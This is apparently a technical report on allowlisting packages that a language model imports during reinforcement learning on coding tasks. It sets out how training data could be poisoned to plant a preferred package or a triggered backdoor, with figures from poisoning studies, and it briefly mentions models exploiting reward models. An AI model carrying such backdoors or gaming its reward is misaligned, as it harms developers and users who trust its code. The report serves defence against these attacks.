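# Dependency and import allowlists for code generated during reinforcement learning

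## How code is rewarded in training, and where packages come in

A dependency allowlist names the software packages a program may use, often down to the exact version, and blocks all others. This report covers allowlists for programs that a language model writes during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from running tests, which measure what a program does but rarely check which packages it used. An attacker who slips tasks into the training set could use that gap to teach the model to use a package the attacker controls. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests an allowlist against such an attack during reinforcement learning, so the case for one rests mostly on evidence from related settings and on how training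 and packaging work.

### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is. The Tulu team replaced it with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. They used this for mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints, but it suits code equally well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, predefined test cases determined whether answers to competition problems were correct. The developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such reward models in large training runs. The program that turns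 an answer into a reward is called the verifier, and for code it is nearly always a test suite.

Suppose the task is to write a function that fetches a web page and returns its second-level headings. The training set stores this prompt with tests that the model never sees. The tests serve a saved page from a local address, call the function and compare its result with the correct list. Liu and Zhang (2025) trained on 12,000 samples, each a prompt with tests, in *Code-R1*, a small open reproduction of DeepSeek's recipe for code.

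The model then makes several complete attempts at the task, known as rollouts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) drew eight per prompt in *Backdoors in RLVR*, a study of planted behaviours in this kind of training, while *DeepSeekMath* (2024) drew 64. On a small task, a rollout is one short program, but it can also be a long working session. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes training agents to fix bugs in real code repositories, using a command line, a file editor and a tool for submitting their work. Most of the solved attempts in its data took between 20 and 60 turns.

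Training systems usually run this untrusted code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed software, so that it can do no damage. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one container per task as the typical arrangement for software agents and proposes a lighter substitute that needs about 5% of the disk space. In the *Sandbox Fusion Example* from the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, the trainer instead sends each generated program to a remote service that runs it under a memory limit.

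The SWE-Master setup has roughly 13,000 container images. It disables `git log` and `git show`, which could have revealed the reference solution. It leaves the network open so that agents can install packages. This is sensible if the aim is realistic software work, but it means that an agent can bring new outside code into the container through the packages it chooses.

Once the program has run, the verifier scores it. SWE-Master's basic rule gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests include some that failed because of the bug and some that already passed and must keep passing. If an agent runs out of time or turns, the system submits whatever the agent has and gives half the reward. If the container fails to start, the system leaves the attempt out of training. None of these rules depend on what the program imported.

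A raw reward of 1 does not yet tell the training algorithm how far to move the model, since a pass means little on a task that every attempt solves. DeepSeekMath's answer, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, mean is the average of the group's rewards, and std is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. Training makes the model more likely to repeat an output with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat one with a negative advantage, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

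Say six of eight attempts at the headings task pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failing one about −1.73. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task that round. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so the version in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of this algorithm, includes a small positive constant to prevent this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, because the divisor is then small. SWE-Master's developers dropped the division for this sort of reason and instead subtracted the average reward of the *other* rollouts, which would give about +0.29 and −0.86 in the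 example.

In the outcome-based form of GRPO, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the line that imports a library gets as much credit for a pass as the code that solves the task. If programs using two different libraries pass equally often, the updates roughly cancel over many rollouts and the model's preference between them stays about the same, apart from random drift. If programs using one library pass more often, for whatever reason, training makes that library more likely. The reason depends partly on how the task and its tests were written.

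DeepSeekMath's training objective includes a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, which should limit changes in import habits along with other behavior. SWE-Master removes that penalty so the model can optimize for the reward more freely.

### What an import line sets in motion

Here is a program that a model might write for the headings task.

```python
from urllib.request import urlopen
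from bs4 import BeautifulSoup

def headings(url):
    page = urlopen(url).read()
    soup = BeautifulSoup(page, "html.parser")
    return [h.get_text() for h in soup.find_all("h2")]
```

The first line loads a module from Python's standard library, which comes with Python. The second loads `bs4`, which belongs to Beautiful Soup, a popular library for pulling data out of web pages. Someone has to install Beautiful Soup before the second line will work.

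A package is the unit of software that an installer fetches by name, and an import name is what code uses to load the module once it is installed. For example, the package `beautifulsoup4` has the import name `bs4`. Programmers use the word "package" loosely for both, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains the difference. The two names usually match, as with `numpy`, but only by convention. The image library Pillow loads as `PIL`, and the package `attrs` supplies two import names, `attrs` and `attr`.

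Packages come from a registry, a public index that an installer such as Python's `pip` searches by name. Python's default registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), where all Python developers can publish and download packages, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*. Package names on a registry must be unique, but import names need not be, so two unrelated packages can both supply a module called `bs4`. PyPI also does not enforce any relation between a package's name and its import names. The guide therefore warns that anyone who sees `import foo` and installs the package `foo` may get something unintended, possibly malicious.

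Ordinary use of Beautiful Soup comes close to this problem. PyPI has a package called `bs4`, which is harmless only because the right person owns it. In *bs4 0.0.2*, Leonard Richardson describes it as a dummy he created to prevent namesquatting and directs visitors to `beautifulsoup4`. A third name, `BeautifulSoup`, leads to the discontinued previous version, which is "probably not what you want", according to Beautiful Soup's documentation. The operating system Debian distributes the current library as `python3-bs4`. A person can quickly find the right name, but a model writing an install command from memory has several plausible names to choose from, and anyone can register those not yet taken.

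Installing `beautifulsoup4` also installs the packages it requires. Its metadata, in a copy kept by the genetics software project GeneNetwork, lists two required packages, `soupsieve` and `typing-extensions`, and optional ones such as `lxml` and `html5lib`. The required packages are transitive dependencies of the scraper, meaning the installer fetches them because `beautifulsoup4` needs them, although their names don't appear in the scraper's code. Their code is now in the same container, so the person running the training has to trust their authors too.

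Versions add another source of variation. Each release of a package has a version number, and a requirement can name a range. Beautiful Soup's metadata specifies `soupsieve>1.2`, which any later release satisfies, including ones not yet written. The same program installed in March and in September may therefore run different code. Sometimes even the package behind a name changes. According to Beautiful Soup's home page, a more recent version will soon take over the PyPI name `beautifulsoup`, breaking old Python 2 programs that rely on the previous one. Pinning a version avoids this variation by naming one exact release, often with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all.

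### Two programs, one test suite

A second attempt at the same task might look like this.

```python
from urllib.request import urlopen
import lxml.html

def headings(url):
    page = urlopen(url).read()
    tree = lxml.html.fromstring(page)
    return [h.text_content() for h in tree.iter("h2")]
```

Given an ordinary page, both functions return the same list. The tests compare lists and don't check which packages the code uses, so both functions pass and get the same reward and advantage. A version that used only the standard library, or one built on a package uploaded yesterday, would get the same result as long as its list was correct.

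Larger test suites also check only behaviour, in some cases by design. For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) wrote 28 specifications for web backends, the server side of an application, and asked models to build each one in 14 frameworks across six programming languages. The tests only send requests to the finished application and check the replies, so one set of functional tests per specification works for all 14 frameworks, including Django in Python and Actix in Rust. *BackendForge* (2026) also tests finished services only through web requests, with 7,890 test items. This is good design for a benchmark, since it judges the behaviour that users care about, but in a training verifier it means that the reward carries no information about where the behaviour came from.

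BaxBench's prompts, however, name the framework and the available packages, so the model does not choose them freely. The benchmark shows that its tests would not detect a departure from that instruction, though the program could still fail if the container did not have the other framework installed. Some tests do restrict the choice of library. If a test replaces one library's download function with a fake, a program that downloads pages another way will probably fail. Test pages with broken markup could also distinguish the two scrapers above, since parsers repair errors differently. But these are side effects of how the test was written, and nobody should rely on them as a control.

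Because the tests don't check which libraries the code uses, the choice depends on the model's habits. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight models import when the prompt does not name a library. Asked a hundred times each to write the initial code for a web scraper, all eight used Beautiful Soup and the download library Requests every time. Across 525 benchmark tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries. Responses used NumPy, a numerical library, for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The benchmark prompt told the models to use an external library, which probably inflates that last figure, although other wordings gave similar preferences. The models are also old (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger ones), so the exact figures deserve little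 weight.

Even when the models were free to choose packages, they settled on a few defaults. Twist and colleagues suspect that these defaults come from the code the models learned from, and possibly from later fine-tuning. In ordinary use, the defaults are mostly sound, well-maintained libraries. But if tests accept any package that produces the right result, pass rates alone would not reveal that a model had switched from one package to another.

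### Closing the choice

An allowlist settles this choice by rule. Generated code may use what is on the list, and anything else is unapproved, even if it is harmless. The rule can apply to three different objects, and people who talk about "allowlisting imports" often mean only one of them.

The import names in the code are the easiest to check. In the first scraper they are `urllib.request` and `bs4`, and a simple tool can read them before the program runs. But an import name does not identify the code behind it. Another package could supply `bs4`, or the code may not have been installed as a package at all. According to Beautiful Soup's home page, developers can copy the `bs4/` directory into an application and start using it. A directory with the same name but entirely different contents would also pass a check on names.

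The packages installed are `beautifulsoup4`, `soupsieve` and `typing-extensions`. A rule on installed packages covers transitive dependencies that reading the code would miss, and it stops an install command from fetching a lookalike package. It needs a reliable table that maps `bs4` to `beautifulsoup4`, because the registry does not guarantee that connection. It also does not specify a release, so approving `beautifulsoup4` means approving whatever its owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's account, publishes next.

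An allowlist can specify which code is approved by listing exact package versions, and ideally individual files, since a single release can include several. For example, PyPI lists two files for the dummy package `bs4 0.0.2`, a source archive and a prebuilt one, each with its own hash. A matching hash shows that the file is the one somebody approved, but not that it deserved approval.

The three lists also have to agree. If `beautifulsoup4` is on the list but its dependency `soupsieve` is not, the installation and then the import fail, and a correct scraper gets a reward of 0, the same as one that returns the wrong headings. Liu and Zhang list a mismatch between the task and its execution environment as a cause of false rewards, along with wrong tests and unsolvable prompts. An incomplete allowlist creates this mismatch, and the model then learns to avoid a library that the list was supposed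 to permit.

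## Deciding what the allowlist has to stop

A bad package can get into generated code in at least four ways, and each needs something different from an attacker:

- A poisoned task comes with tests that pass only if the program uses the attacker's package.
- A task description, or an example the model has learned from, favours the package, and the tests accept any package that works.
- The model invents a package name, and somebody later registers it.
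- The model picks a sound, popular package, and somebody compromises that package.

Training builds a habit of using the package only if the reward favors it, and more training then strengthens the habit. If the reward merely doesn't penalize using the package, the habit has to come from somewhere else, and training leaves it roughly unchanged.

Some of the harm does not depend on learning. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of how coding agents follow installation instructions, points out that installing a Python package can run its author's code before any program imports it. One rollout that installs a hostile package can therefore compromise its container, even if the model never names the package again.

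### Tests that only one package can pass

For this route, the attacker has to control a task's prompt and its tests, plus a package that the training container already holds or can download. The attacker doesn't need to change the program that runs the tests, because most coding datasets include the tests with each task.

Suppose the model tries such a task eight times, and only the two attempts that use the attacker's package pass. GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to use the package. If only one attempt uses it, that attempt gets about +2.65, because the formula rewards rare successes most. If no attempt uses it, all eight fail and the model learns nothing. A package that the model picks 1% of the time would appear in about 8% of groups of eight, or 47% of groups of 64. A name the model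 has never seen would rarely appear unless the task text mentioned it, and a reviewer could notice the mention.

These tasks would be hard to filter out by their tests alone, because plenty of legitimate tasks also ask for a program in a particular library and test features that only that library has. Dropping every task with such tests would remove the poisoned ones, but it would also remove useful training data.

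The closest experiment is the backdoor study by Guo and colleagues. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a pattern in the input, called the trigger, activates it. They mixed 200 poisoned prompts into each training set, about 2% of the data on average, and left the verifier unchanged. Each poisoned prompt combined a harmful request with an ordinary problem whose answer could be checked, and added a long set of rules (the trigger) and worked examples. The verifier checked only the ordinary problem. The examples showed a refusal ending the whole response, so a model that refused never reached that problem and got no reward, while a model that complied could go on to solve it and be rewarded.

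For code generation, the clean data consisted of 10,000 programming problems. After training on the mixture, five models gave harmful answers to between 62.8% and 76.3% of triggered requests, compared with 9.0% to 24.6% before training. After training on the clean problems alone, the range was 10.8% to 25.8%. Coding scores stayed within a point of the cleanly trained models' scores, so an ordinary coding benchmark would not have revealed the harmful behavior.

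Guo and colleagues also found that adding more clean data to the same number of poisoned prompts made little difference. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a similar claim about pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. If the same is true of packages, developers can't count on a large training set to dilute the poisoned data.

The payload in this experiment was harmful answers, not packages, and it's not obvious how far the result carries over. GRPO works only from rewards, so it treats an import like any other behaviour that separates passes from failures. But Guo and colleagues argue that the model could already produce the harmful answers, though rarely, and that training amplified them. They selected prompts on which a set of stand-in models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and the attack lost 31% of its effect when they skipped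 that selection. This fits the arithmetic above, where the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. The route therefore seems plausible for packages the model already uses now and then, but doubtful for names it never produces. They also say their method is limited for now to general jailbreak backdoors, with long triggers that are easier to detect than the short ones used in fine-tuning attacks.

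The prompts and tests used in this kind of training can come from outside, and Guo and colleagues poisoned it using only the prompts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO with rule-based rewards "essentially robust to preference data poisoning", because no outsider supplies judgements about which answer is better. That is right, but it covers only preference labels. The same paper mentions work by Blagoev and colleagues, who poisoned GRPO in a decentralised system where untrusted computers generate the attempts.

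An attacker could plant a task most easily through a public dataset. The study of near-constant poison counts also notes that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate them. Software agents increasingly write the training environments. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the company's sandbox system, says that building enough environments by hand is impractical, so agents build them and an internal platform checks their quality. A quality check could catch a test that favours one package, but probably only if somebody designed it to.

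### Nudges that the tests ignore

An attacker with less control than this may still succeed by influencing text that the model reads or imitates, such as a task description, an example file in a repository or data from an earlier training stage. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the tests, but their package has to work well enough to pass them.

In this situation the reward mostly fails to push the model away, because attempts pass equally often with either package.

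Ties like this may not last, though. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studied models pretrained from scratch on mixtures of mathematics datasets and then trained with reinforcement learning on school-level word problems. Within the first pass through the problems, the models settled on one dataset's answer format and largely dropped the others. The switch coincided with the biggest gain in accuracy, so that format probably produced more correct answers. A stronger penalty for diverging from the original model preserved some of the other formats at a similar final accuracy. The same could happen with packages. If the attacker's example happens to be good code, attempts that copy it will pass more often, and the reward will favour the package along with the code. This is only an analogy from mathematics, but it is a reason to be cautious about setups like SWE-Master's, which drop the penalty.

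In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in its training data, so a doctored answer teaches the doctored behaviour directly. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. If it uses a package because the prompt recommended it, the model may mostly learn to follow recommendations, and return to its usual library once the recommendation is gone. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with packages.

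The best evidence on packages themselves comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 coding samples from a public dataset. In 200 of them, they changed only the written reasoning before each answer, adding material about web scrapers that import a library called `bs5`. None of the 200 samples was a web-scraping task. After fine-tuning on this data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imported `bs5` instead of the genuine `bs4` in 98% of its responses to requests for scrapers.

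This was their most successful attack. The same method made a model recommend a fictional chemistry textbook in 79% of relevant answers, and repeat a false claim about aromatic molecules in 43%. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the difference partly to import lines being distinctive and easy to learn. That seems right, and it suggests that a coding model's knowledge of real libraries may not protect it.

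Filtering the data did not help much either. A Gemini model that rated the reasoning for consistency caught 18% of the better-disguised samples, at a setting that also discarded 14% of clean ones. The test used chemistry samples, so the figure for code may differ.

But the 98% counts import lines in responses, and reinforcement learning would also run the code. If `bs5` isn't available in the container, the import fails, the tests fail, and attempts that use `bs4` get the higher reward. The correction would start slowly, because a model that writes `bs5` 98% of the time will do so in all eight attempts in about 85% of groups, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If somebody has published a working `bs5`, the tests pass and the correction never starts. An allowlist that refuses the import makes the tests fail again, so the model can unlearn the habit. All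 this assumes that some training tasks involve web scraping, so that the habit gets tested.

Two other experiments show what happens to such unexercised habits. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models to run a hostile shell command when a tool's output contained a trigger. The fine-tuning damaged the models' ordinary coding ability, so the researchers added a short stage of GRPO on 100 to 200 coding tasks to repair it.

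| Model | Measure | Before poisoning | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 4B | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B | Attack success | n/a | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9B | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 9B | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B | Attack success | n/a | 84.1% | 83.8% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports with tests, and TerminalBench-Lite consists of command-line tasks. The smaller model recovered most or all of its performance. The larger model recovered little according to the raw scores, but its recovery looks much better without the runs that hit the time limit. The backdoor remained almost fully intact in both models.

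Syros and colleagues conclude that training on benign behaviour is not an effective defence against backdoors. Their evidence is a little narrower than that conclusion, because the attacker ran the GRPO stage, it lasted only 12 or 22 steps, and the poisoning was heavy, with half as many poisoned samples as clean ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address some of these limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then ran a clean pipeline, as an unsuspecting developer would. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, their 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's download command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, and on 92.7% after GRPO. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.5% after GRPO.

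Neither study planted a package. Both used ordinary tasks for reinforcement learning, so the trigger presumably never appeared and the reward couldn't penalize the triggered behavior. A preference for `bs5` that appears only with a trigger would probably survive training for the same reason. An unconditional preference would show up whenever the model wrote a scraper, so the verifier or an allowlist could catch it.

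Text can also redirect a finished model without further training. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) does this through the instruction files that developers download for their coding agents.

### Names that the model invents

This attack requires no access to the training data. Models sometimes write the name of a package that does not exist, and anyone can register that name and wait for generated code to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it in April 2025.

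The most careful recent measurement is *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Its November 2026 version replaces all his earlier figures. Churilov put almost 40,000 Python and JavaScript programming questions to each of five models, collecting 199,840 responses in total: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He counted a package name as invented only if two separate checks, run in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, failed to find it in the live registry, or if someone had created the package after the model named it.

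By this measure, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were inventions, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one. The study he replicated, on models from 2023 and 2024, found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. So the highest rates have fallen, at least among leading models, but the lowest are about the same. Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript.

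All five models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which are a single edit away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registers one of the 104 can reach users of several companies' models at once. Churilov suggests that the models share training material in which people refer to packages informally, or that they overextend naming conventions. If he's right, changing the model would not remove the problem.

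His corrections are also useful to anyone building an allowlist. The earlier list of shared names included 26 correct import names whose packages have different names on PyPI. A checker that confuses import names with package names would reject a lot of good code. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which studied coding models that run on a user's own machine, had a related problem. Its classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names as hallucinated, but only half of those were missing from PyPI. The others existed and had suspicious-looking metadata. One of them was `pil`, which is easily mistaken for Pillow.

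People occasionally register invented names. Of the 2,282 distinct names in Churilov's data, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of those packages carried malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers and defenders also register such names, so the number of attacks is uncertain. His list of shared names had been public by accident for those six months, but the names on it were registered no more often than the rest. That is mildly reassuring, though the comparison was too small to detect a rise from about 1% to anything below about 10%.

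More worryingly, the models still recommend at least 23 package names that once hosted malware, even though the registries have removed those packages.

All these figures come from finished models answering single questions. If they applied during training, a run with 12,000 tasks and eight attempts at each would produce roughly 2,100 to 3,300 programs that refer to a nonexistent package. The real number could be far lower for competition problems, which seldom need outside packages, or higher for a weak model early in training.

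While an invented package name remains unregistered, the reward usually pushes the model away from it, because the import fails and so the tests fail too. This is less dependable in long sessions, where an agent can try to install the invented package, read the error message, install a real one and finish the task. The command that named the invented package then gets the same credit as the rest of the session. Once an attacker registers the name and supplies working code, even a short program that imports the package gets full reward, and checking only whether the package exists in the registry will not catch the problem.

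An attacker spends little. Churilov estimates that querying models at the scale of his study costs about $1,160. Registering a package is free and requires an email address, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.

### Good packages that somebody compromises

In the last route, the attacker compromises a package the model would have chosen anyway, by taking over a maintainer's account or getting hostile code into a release in some other way. Everyone who installs that release receives the hostile code. The reward doesn't change, because the package still works.

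Coding models tend to use the same few libraries, which makes this worse. Every scraper in the experiment by Twist and colleagues used Beautiful Soup and Requests, so a malicious release of either library would have reached anyone who installed the latest version to run a scraper. An attacker could also compromise a transitive dependency such as `soupsieve`.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes compromised maintainer accounts and malicious updates among the ways hostile code could enter an agent's environment. It compares them to two attacks on ordinary software. Intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and a trusted maintainer planted a backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils. These attacks show that the route works against ordinary software users, and a training container that downloads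 the same release is exposed in the same way. Even without an experiment, it is reasonable to infer that the route would work against training too.

### How much of this is demonstrated

Nobody has publicly demonstrated any of the four routes from start to finish during reinforcement learning. The invented names and the compromised packages have the best evidence, because registries have already removed malware of both kinds and the attacker needs no access to the training process. How often a training run would install such a package is still inferred.

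Chaudhari and colleagues demonstrated the important part of the nudge by showing that a small amount of altered data can change which package a model imports. Whether that preference survives later reinforcement learning has to be inferred from backdoors with other payloads, but the inference is fairly good if the preference depends on a trigger. Tests that demand the attacker's package require a longer inference. Guo and colleagues showed that poisoned tasks can make the reward itself work against the developer, but with harmful answers that the model could already produce. This route is still the most worrying if it works, because it's the only one where the reward reliably pushes the model towards the package.

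Developers can write an allowlist without predicting which of these an attacker will use. A list of package names blocks `bs5` whether it came from a rigged test, a doctored example or the model's own invention, unless someone has talked the developers into approving it. Stopping a compromised release of `beautifulsoup4` requires pinned versions.

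## Choosing which packages to approve

An allowlist can't block `bs5` if somebody has added `bs5` to it, so its entries need to come from a source the attacker can't write to. The best source is usually the reference solutions, the example programs that come with many coding tasks and show that the tests work. The imports in a trusted solution are good evidence of which packages honest work on that task needs.

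### Five tasks, twelve packages

Suppose a developer has these five tasks.

| Task | Where it came from | Imports in the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the headings from a web page | Developer's own staff | `urllib.request`, `bs4` |
| Make thumbnails of images | Developer's own staff | `pathlib`, `PIL` |
| Sort log entries by date | Contractor, solution reviewed | `re`, `dateutil` |
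| Send a settings file to a web service | Contractor, solution reviewed | `yaml`, `requests`, `settings` |
| Collect the links on a web page | Public dataset, nobody has checked it | `urllib.request`, `bs5` |

The developer starts by approving the standard library, which includes `urllib.request`, `pathlib` and `re`. Python lists these modules in `sys.stdlib_module_names`. The list varies slightly between versions, so the developer should take it from the version in the training container. These modules need no package review, but some can run shell commands or open network connections. For a narrow job, the developer can allow much less than most general coding tasks need. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool that runs model-written functions on genetic sequences, accepts imports only from a short list and refuses built-in functions such as `open` and `eval`.

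Next, a script collects the imports from the trusted solutions, which here means the first four. It should parse the code, because a plain text search also picks up many terms that aren't packages. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* originally searched whole responses and counted aliases like `np`, submodules like `nn` and the word `github` as packages. After the detector was switched to parsing code blocks, the share of prompts on which the paper's system gave up fell from 79% to 57%, although the two sets of prompts only partly overlapped. In the example, `settings` is a file in the task's own repository, so it doesn't belong on a list of packages.

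Parsing still misses packages that a program needs but never imports directly. For example, a scraper that calls `BeautifulSoup(page, "lxml")` needs `lxml`, which Beautiful Soup imports internally.

The script now imports `bs4`, `PIL`, `dateutil`, `yaml` and `requests`, and only `requests` matches the name of the right package. Cannon (2025) notes in *PEP 794* that Python has no easy and accurate way to get from an import name to a package name, so many tools rely on a hand-made table. The table in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* has 15 entries, the one in *Names Can Hurt* has 24, and Churilov used one with about 1,157. Even 15 entries can be enough for mainstream work. In the Bayesian study, six models wrote 1,134 programs for tasks that use libraries heavily, and the only imports that looked invented were `dateutil` and `cv2`, which are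 both correct.

A developer building an allowlist can inspect the candidate packages to see which modules each one supplies. Installing a package may run its author's code, so this calls for an isolated container or a tool that avoids installation. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ModuleGuard*, built such a tool, which identifies the modules from a package's files with over 95% accuracy. *No More Import Errors* (2026), which restricts models to valid imports when they write tests, lists compiled modules and names created at runtime among the likely gaps in automatic extraction.

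Inspecting the files in a package can also reveal conflicts with other packages. Zhu and colleagues give the example of `board` and `adafruit-blinka`, which both contain a file called `board.py`. If a project needs both, the installer overwrites one file with the other. They found that 108 of 3,711 popular GitHub projects had been affected by conflicts of this general kind at some point. The developer should therefore check that no two packages on the allowlist provide the same module.

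Cannon proposed a metadata field in which packages declare their import names, and the Python community approved it in the *PEP 794* discussion. The field will save some of the work of matching imports to packages, but package owners fill it in, and an attacker could declare `bs4`. The proposal says tools should treat the field as potentially inaccurate, so any mapping it suggests still needs to be checked.

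The mapping should apply only to import lines. If a program runs `pip install cv2`, the installer fetches whatever package is called `cv2`. A checker that first translated the name to `opencv-python` would approve the command and allow a package from an unknown publisher. *Names Can Hurt* avoids this by consulting its table only when PyPI has no package with the original name. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) called this risk "import-squatting" and found about 3,500 candidates on PyPI, but no abuse among the 50 checked by hand.

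The allowlist also needs the transitive dependencies of the approved packages. Beautiful Soup depends on `soupsieve` and `typing-extensions`, `python-dateutil` depends on `six`, and `requests` depends on four other packages. `PySocks` stays off the list because it is optional: the `requests` metadata in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *what is core metadata* requires it only if the user asks for the `socks` feature. The developer should work out the dependencies inside the training container, because they can vary with the operating system and Python version. Even two prebuilt files of the same release may carry different metadata, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications*.

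A person then reviews each package, including the seven that no solution mentions. The reviewer needs to confirm that the package is the project people mean by that name, and find out who publishes it and what it does when installed and used. *Preflight* (2026) automates part of this. It finds the functions that a program uses from a package, has a language model write short programs that call them, and examines what happens when those programs run. This could expose a package that steals files as soon as a program calls it, but malicious code that waits for a certain date might do nothing during the test.

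The finished list could look like this.

| Import name | Package | Also installs | Needed for | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bs4` | `beautifulsoup4` | `soupsieve`, `typing-extensions` | Headings | JM |
| `PIL` | `pillow` | – | Thumbnails | JM |
| `dateutil` | `python-dateutil` | `six` | Log entries | RK |
| `yaml` | `PyYAML` | – | Settings | RK |
| `requests` | `requests` | `certifi`, `charset-normalizer`, `idna`, `urllib3` | Settings | JM |

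A real record would also include dates and the reviewer's reasons for accepting each dependency. If the contractor later turns out to be compromised, the developer can use the record to find the three entries that were justified by the contractor's tasks. *Names Can Hurt* forbids speculative additions to its mapping table, and the same rule makes sense here, since every unused entry adds a package that someone has to review and an attacker could use.

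As a last check, the developer runs the four trusted solutions in a container that holds only these twelve packages. This would catch a missing `lxml`. The fifth task's solution would fail in this container, which is a good reason to review that task.

### When the tasks approve their own packages

Reading four solutions is easy, but a training run may have 12,000 tasks. A script could collect the imports from all of them in minutes, including `bs5` from the fifth task. It would then find the package that the attacker has published under that name, confirm that the solution passes its tests, and add the package to the allowlist.

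This circularity affects any list compiled automatically from the training data. Requiring a package to appear in, say, ten tasks would help little, because an attacker who can plant one task can probably plant ten. The poisoning experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Chaudhari and colleagues each used 200 examples.

Requiring a package to appear in several independent sources is better, because an attacker then has to get it into all of them. But sources are often less independent than they look. Public datasets copy from one another, and one contractor may supply several of them. If language models wrote the reference solutions, the sources may also share mistakes, including invented package names. In Churilov's data, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invented 344 of the same package names. Tests would remove such names only until somebody registered them. The rule would also reject legitimate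 specialist packages that only one source uses, so a reviewer would still have to check those.

Package age is easy to check and catches attacks that use newly registered packages. The Bayesian study flagged packages that had appeared within the previous 180 days and had another warning sign, such as no named author. This rule produced ten flags that a registry lookup missed, all for two packages named in the prompts. Neither package was judged malicious, and the flags were given a confidence of only about 0.30, based on engineering judgement. An attacker can get around an age limit by registering a package and waiting. An age limit also doesn't protect against a malicious release of an old package.

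A maintainer's history should be harder to fake, but tools often use weak substitutes for it. In *Names Can Hurt*, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supplied 82% of the classifier's signal. An attacker can add a link in a minute, and *Names Can Hurt* acknowledges that PyPI's public interface reports no maintainers for most projects. An attacker can also take over an account with a real history. PyPI describes attacks in which somebody buys the expired domain behind a maintainer's email address and resets the password. It now checks for expired domains, which makes this harder.

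Human review is the only one of these measures that lets someone consider what a package is for and whether it makes sense for the task. A reviewer would probably ask why a scraper needs `bs5` instead of the usual `bs4`. But reviewers get tired, and few will read every line of a large library. They would be unlikely to catch something like the XZ Utils backdoor.

It seems best to use the automatic signals only to prioritize packages for review, and to have a person approve each addition to the list. If nobody has time to review a package, it stays off the list. This means losing some training tasks, but the alternative is to approve packages based on evidence from tasks that an attacker may have written.

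### Why existence is not enough

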